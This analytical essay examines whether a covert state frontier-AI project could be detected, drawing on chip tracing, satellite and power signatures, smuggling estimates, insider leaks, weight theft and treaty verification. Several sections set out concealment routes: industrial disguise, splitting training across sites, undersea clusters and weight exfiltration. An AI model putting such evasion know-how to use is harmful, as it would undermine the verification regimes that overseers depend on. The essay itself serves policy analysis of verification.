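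In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a cluster can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They calculated that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. Smaller clusters can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and shops.

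| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide | Detectable if nobody tries to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | No estimate | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 above this power | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Between 1,325 and 30,000 above this power | Much harder |
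| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 above this power | Not by its appearance or power use |

The evidence for the limit at 10,000 comes from one small test. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one test and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, without relying on another state's cooperation.

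Electricity records are less useful than pictures. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, as do metal smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500, so a load of 130 megawatts would not identify a site as an AI project. Outsiders also need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a government hiding a project would not allow that.

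All these judgements are less certain if the state is actively hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge they did not study concealment in much depth.

### Counting the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. A covert project would therefore have to get its chips from known factories, much as Israel had to get heavy water from one of very few producers. China has a large chipmaker, SMIC, whose sales would presumably be harder for foreigners to count.

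Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in these two groups, leaving about a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

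This limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips is ten times the cluster described above. It also holds only if no company with traced chips is running a secret project. A government could ask a well-known company to run one, and the chips would still have a known owner. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the world's chips.

### Networks, repairs and sites under the sea

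The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results. One design for 8,192 chips uses 292 network switches, and the cables linking the chips to the first layer of switches reach only about 50 metres. Engineers therefore pack the chips close together, which makes the site more conspicuous. The data traffic stays inside the building, so someone monitoring the internet would see little of it.

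The equipment also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about two an hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector or cleaning a fibre. A large cluster therefore needs people on site who can see how big it is.

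Teague and colleagues, in their September 2026 study, doubt that a state would hide a large cluster under water, mainly because it would be hard to repair. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a sealed 240-kilowatt capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, but nobody could repair those until the capsule came up. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each, and nobody has verified an underwater capsule that powerful. Supplying the electricity would be feasible, and seawater makes cooling easier.

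Such a site might be very hard to find once it was running. In most coastal waters, natural changes in sea temperature would mask its heat. Another country would probably have to place sensors inside the host state's territorial waters to hear it, and its transformers would hum much like a wind farm or a pumping station. Construction would be easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skills as building the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

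Teague and colleagues conclude that ordinary industrial buildings are easier hiding places than the seabed, because nobody would think much of the deliveries or the staff. They also rank underground sites as easier than the seabed, mainly because technicians can reach the equipment. Outsiders might find either kind of site more easily than an underwater one after construction, but they would be less likely to notice it being built. Iraq used a similar industrial disguise when it said that its calutron plant at Tarmiya made transformers.

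### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also divide a training run between several data centres. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual network bandwidth. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) listed such methods among the trends that will make limits on computing power harder to enforce, along with newer chips that fit the same computing power into smaller buildings.

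Splitting a project across many sites makes each one harder to recognise but gives outsiders more sites to find. If a project has 100 sites of 1,000 chips each, and each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is found is 87 per cent. If the chance per site is 0.2 per cent, the total falls to 18 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance per site, and the chances may not be independent, because one manager or supplier might know about all the sites. An outsider who found a single site would see a small data centre like thousands of others, with nothing to show that it belonged to a larger project.

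### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling gives some quantitative evidence of how many chips can escape official notice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

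The researchers combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China. Court documents and press reports describe cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The researchers reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent (a note gives the upper figure as 60). The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

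The second estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). They then added a share for chips that bypass the dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, but their ranges are so wide that these would probably have overlapped anyway. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are also compatible with Epoch AI's. They add little independent support, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed from CNAS's model of the dealers.

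Tracing individual shipments uncovers only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. Checks at data centres can reveal larger numbers of missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows that none may have reached China.

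Outsiders therefore learned fairly quickly that the trade existed, and reporters were interviewing dealers by 2024, but estimates of its size still differ by more than a factor of five. A state might keep its secret better than dealers who need to attract customers. But it would also have to gather its chips at one or more sites and run them, which the smugglers did not have to do.

### How much a state could divert

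The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. It also estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China would begin diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the plan would be competent.

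In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The forecasters' median is 1.5 million, before they allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the share is so small. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace most of the others through the manufacturers' customer records. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and a little of the scenario, says the forecasters expect these methods to find 98.5 per cent of all chips. That is far more than anyone has managed from public information. Epoch AI has matched about 78 per cent of chips to an owner and far fewer to a building. The plan therefore depends on both governments opening company records and admitting inspectors.

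The smuggling figures also make 1.4 per cent look low as an upper limit. If smugglers moved about 3 per cent of the world's computing power and investigators noticed only a quarter of it, more than 2 per cent went unnoticed. The forecasters could reasonably reply that American enforcement was weak in those years, and that inspectors inside China could find many of the smuggled chips. But their estimate then depends heavily on assuming that American enforcement will be competent.

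According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a project with the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce AI that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. One reader objected that, without the deal, the scenario has companies reaching superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, only about a year later, and asked why the covert project would take ten times as long. The forecasters answered that progress depends heavily on computing power. In one version of the scenario, the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about 100 million, or 200 times as many, were doing AI research shortly before the deal. If progress were proportional to computing power, the covert project would need 200 years to do one year's work, so the forecasters must already be assuming that it uses its chips much more efficiently or benefits from research done elsewhere. They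 admit that members of their team had different intuitions and that they are still very uncertain.

Other objections suggest the danger is smaller. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70 per cent. The reader also believed that most chips break after about five years of use, so a decade-long project would need a new secret supply. The 70 per cent is a personal guess, and Biopreparat hid its purpose from Britain and the United States for more than a decade. The argument about replacement chips is stronger if the deal actually brings all new chip production under control.

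### Purpose and algorithms

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner uses it for. Epoch AI says on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even with a perfect analysis of a site "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers and sometimes keep the arrangements secret. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a prohibited model the next, and the cooling equipment and power line would look much the same. American officials had a similar problem at Dimona, where they could see the reactor but not the separation plant.

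Progress in algorithms is even harder to observe. A better training method lets developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, much as centrifuges reduced the electricity needed to enrich uranium. Another reader of *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Limits on giant clusters would then not be enough. Someone else replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, but gave no evidence for the figure. If that is right, a project with few chips would improve its methods slowly unless it could copy them from others.

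The AI Futures Project's plan requires AI companies to publish their research, so a covert project could copy a great deal. The forecasters try to limit this risk by having regulators slow down work on algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. Without this restriction, a hidden cluster that was too small to be dangerous when the deal began could become dangerous later by using better algorithms, even if it added no chips.

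## Which lessons carry over to AI and which are disputed

In the four historical cases, people revealed more about a secret programme's purpose than instruments did. Whether insiders would also expose a covert AI project depends on how many people it needs and how much they know.

### How many people would know

Few people can improve the most advanced AI models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. A foreign agency could track many of them by name, and Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring where researchers work among the ways to find hidden data centres. If several dozen well-known researchers stopped publishing and nobody could say who employed them, a rival might infer a secret project, as Georgy Flerov did from the silence of American physicists in 1942. Silence would be weaker evidence now because AI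 companies already keep much of their research private.

AI may soon do much of the work of AI researchers. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Scher notes that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

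Grimes's formula for leaks gives a rough estimate of how much the risk of exposure falls when fewer people know a secret. With his highest value for the chance that any one person exposes it, the risk within three years is 88 per cent for 5,000 insiders and 29 per cent for 500.

An automated project would still need some people, because technicians repair large clusters by hand and someone has to buy the chips and guard the building. These people could reveal that a large data centre exists, but they might believe it served ordinary customers. Automation would therefore mainly remove the insiders who know what the data centre is for.

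### Finding and protecting sources

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more valuable. Mulligan is a former CIA officer, and the article presents his own view, though it appeared in the agency's journal, Studies in Intelligence. He expects AI to make satellite analysis and other technical methods cheap for everyone, so they will give no country much advantage. A state could also hide its real telephone calls among ten times as many fake ones, and an agent inside could tell foreign analysts which were real. He adds that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI, and some care more about whether the technology will be safe than about which country wins. Theodore Hall, who went looking for a Soviet officer at 19, also acted on a conviction about who should have a dangerous technology.

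But Mulligan admits that AI will make spies easier to catch. Cameras and small drones can follow a suspected officer around the clock, and software can search old recordings for meetings that nobody noticed at the time. AI also helps people who invent intelligence for money. The Niger documents contained a date that did not exist, an error that a forger could now use a language model to find.

He also concedes that intelligence from human sources loses value as fewer people have access to secrets. His argument is about the value of one more source, so it doesn't address the worry that an automated project might have hardly anyone to recruit.

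Governments can also encourage insiders to come forward without a recruiter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher models rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

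For insiders who might expose a state project, asylum probably matters more than money. US law protects financial whistleblowers, whereas Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for describing Dimona. An insider also has to be able to leave the country. Pasechnik defected during a business trip, and a secret AI laboratory might never allow such trips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower schemes as simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

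Interviews have a similar weakness, because some people lie well. Mulligan cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects worse results in the field. Even a test that was 98 per cent accurate for both groups would flag many innocent people. If inspectors interviewed 10,000 researchers, 50 of whom worked on a secret project, the test would flag 49 of the 50, along with 199 innocent people.

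### China's secret lithography project

A recent case shows that a state can hide specialists but insiders still talk. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a chipmaking machine that only ASML had built before. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

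The project's methods resembled those General Groves used on the Manhattan Project. Former ASML engineers received identity cards in false names and used those names even with colleagues they already knew. The electronics company Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country, and kept its own teams apart so that none knew what the others did. Many members of its chip teams slept at work during the week. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying the parts.

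Outsiders could see some signs of China's lithography project. A team led by ASML's former head of light source technology had filed eight patents in 18 months, and a research institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists. These clues showed that China wanted the machine, which was already known, but not how much progress it had made. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years", although the prototype already existed. Reuters learned of the prototype from people with knowledge of the project.

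The disappearance of known experts gave less warning than might be expected. The recruits included recently retired engineers, whose departure from ASML would have surprised nobody, and European privacy laws limit how far the company can track former staff. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher who suggested that Dutch authorities had a "massive security failure". Western intelligence services may have known more than the public did.

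If the project succeeds, China could make advanced chips without foreign machines, and outsiders would find it harder to count those chips. The project was not an attempt to build advanced AI.

### Stealing the finished product

Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, has the finished product. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that the files can run to terabytes, but that copying them would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. A covert project that started from stolen weights would still need chips to run the model, but it could do without the large training cluster that outsiders are most likely to notice.

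The size of the files gives defenders one advantage. If the only connection out of a data centre carries one megabyte a second, two terabytes take 23 days to leave. But a determined state can combine hacking with recruited employees and tampered hardware over several years. RAND, an American research organisation, describes five levels of security, the highest of which has to withstand spy agencies with a thousand or more staff for such operations.

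Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND work, says only small groups would need the strictest isolation, because most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to a remote secret site. Vetting would also be difficult, because by one measure nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and investigators might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. The Manhattan Project faced the same choice between talent and caution when it hired the communist chemist Clarence Hiskey.

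Keeping a model secret protects its weights in one respect. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract sensitive information from it. Competitors can also train a smaller model to imitate the original's answers. A project that never released its model would avoid both risks.

### Research with no military form

Biopreparat had to make real vaccines to give its fermenters a civilian purpose. An AI company's commercial business already accounts for its chips, staff and secrecy, and the model that writes software for its customers may also be able to plan a cyberattack. So an inspector who walked through the building might see nothing unusual.

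Scher judges that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Only data centres and chips leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. He cites a study of the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

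He lists 28 measures that might help anyway. Companies likely to break a research ban would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Inspectors could work at these companies full time, as American inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could also read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its commercial secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure the company had shown the program all its code and that nobody had learned to fool it.

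Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They think states could eventually verify rules on AI through six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their methods might detect a large training run but miss the small experiments that worry Scher.

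Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers, even for large projects, until engineers solve several open problems. The three layers that rely on people are available now, but their effectiveness is unclear. Sensors help only if inspectors can reach the chips. The IAEA's experience in Iraq suggests that checking declared data centres would be easier than finding undeclared ones.

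### What a delay would cost

The United States learned the purpose of Israel's Dimona site about 30 months after digging began, and it still had several years to respond. AI is advancing much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete successfully half the time. That length, expressed as the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months.

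If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 8.3 times in thirty months, growing by a factor of about 320. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The same trend would take them to about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

A hidden project would probably advance more slowly, because it would have far less computing power than the whole industry. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need big clusters to find out which ones are worth using. He adds that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power slows progress, and what a 30-month delay would mean depends heavily on that question.

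| Speed of the hidden project | Doubling time | Doublings in 30 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the industry now | 3.6 months | 8.3 | 320 times |
| Half | 7.2 months | 4.2 | 18 times |
| A quarter | 14.4 months | 2.1 | 4.2 times |
| A tenth | 36 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |

A long detection lag is also most dangerous when other countries are keeping an agreement. A hidden project moving at a quarter of the industry's present pace would fall far behind if the industry kept that pace, but it would gain a lead if a treaty had stopped everyone else. Stolen weights or published research could increase that lead.

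Institutions may also adapt too slowly. Allison and Herzog point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that tools for detecting nuclear programmes have improved in jumps, usually after a crisis. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 20 times in six years.

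### Deterrence by sabotage

States might not wait for an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by spying and might then secretly corrupt the training process. If that failed, they could openly attack the project's cooling or power supply with computer viruses, and finally use missiles.

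The argument assumes that rivals can see what they need to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to the "relative ease" of espionage and sabotage, and they describe a possible American AI project in the desert as "easily observed by satellite". They say burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

A desert compound is easy to detect because nobody has hidden it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Scher thinks much important research needs only a few chips. Threats can also encourage a government to hide its work, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak. The American misjudgement of 2002 suggests that a state might also attack a project that does not exist.

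Rivals would also need to know how far a project had progressed. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A foreign spy would usually have less evidence than METR did. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

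Deterrence can work even when detection is uncertain, since a government may hold back if it thinks discovery is fairly likely and the punishment severe. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they do not rely on spying alone, but this would require much the same verification as a treaty.

### What a pledge could do without inspection

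Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports their view. The Soviet military accepted that treaty because nobody could check compliance.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine when rivals can believe a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. That is a different promise, but it raises similar difficulties. A public promise is more credible if breaking it would damage the government's reputation at home or abroad, but with powerful AI, the gains from cheating might outweigh that damage. Leaders also change, so a sincere promise may not bind the next government.

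An uninspected pledge is very weak evidence that no secret project exists. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government is cheating. If honest governments always sign and cheating ones sign nine times out of ten, a signature should lower the rival's estimate only to about 18 per cent.

A pledge could do more to change how insiders behave. Scher recommends that leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Biopreparat's scientists, by contrast, later said that nobody had told them about the convention their work violated. If every AI researcher knew of a pledge, an insider troubled by secret work would have a clearer reason to report it. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier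 AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but a government could exempt its own secret project.

A pledge would also make discovery more damaging for the government that broke it. Israel had broken no treaty by building Dimona, but a government caught breaking a public promise would give others a stronger case for sanctions. Patell and Guest add that rivals don't need complete reassurance. Rivals may already doubt that AI can give one country decisive power, so a small increase in trust might be enough to avert a preventive attack.

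Governments may relax once others have pledged to give up a weapon. After the United States gave up biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention followed, Western countries closed intelligence desks while the Soviet programme grew. A pledge would be safer with at least some checks. For example, American and Soviet arms treaties allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and forbade interference. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although none has used this right.

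Closer inspection can give governments knowledge that helps them cheat. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, one reader proposed permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American AI laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. The devices that Baker and colleagues propose could reduce this risk by checking compliance without revealing a company's code, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.
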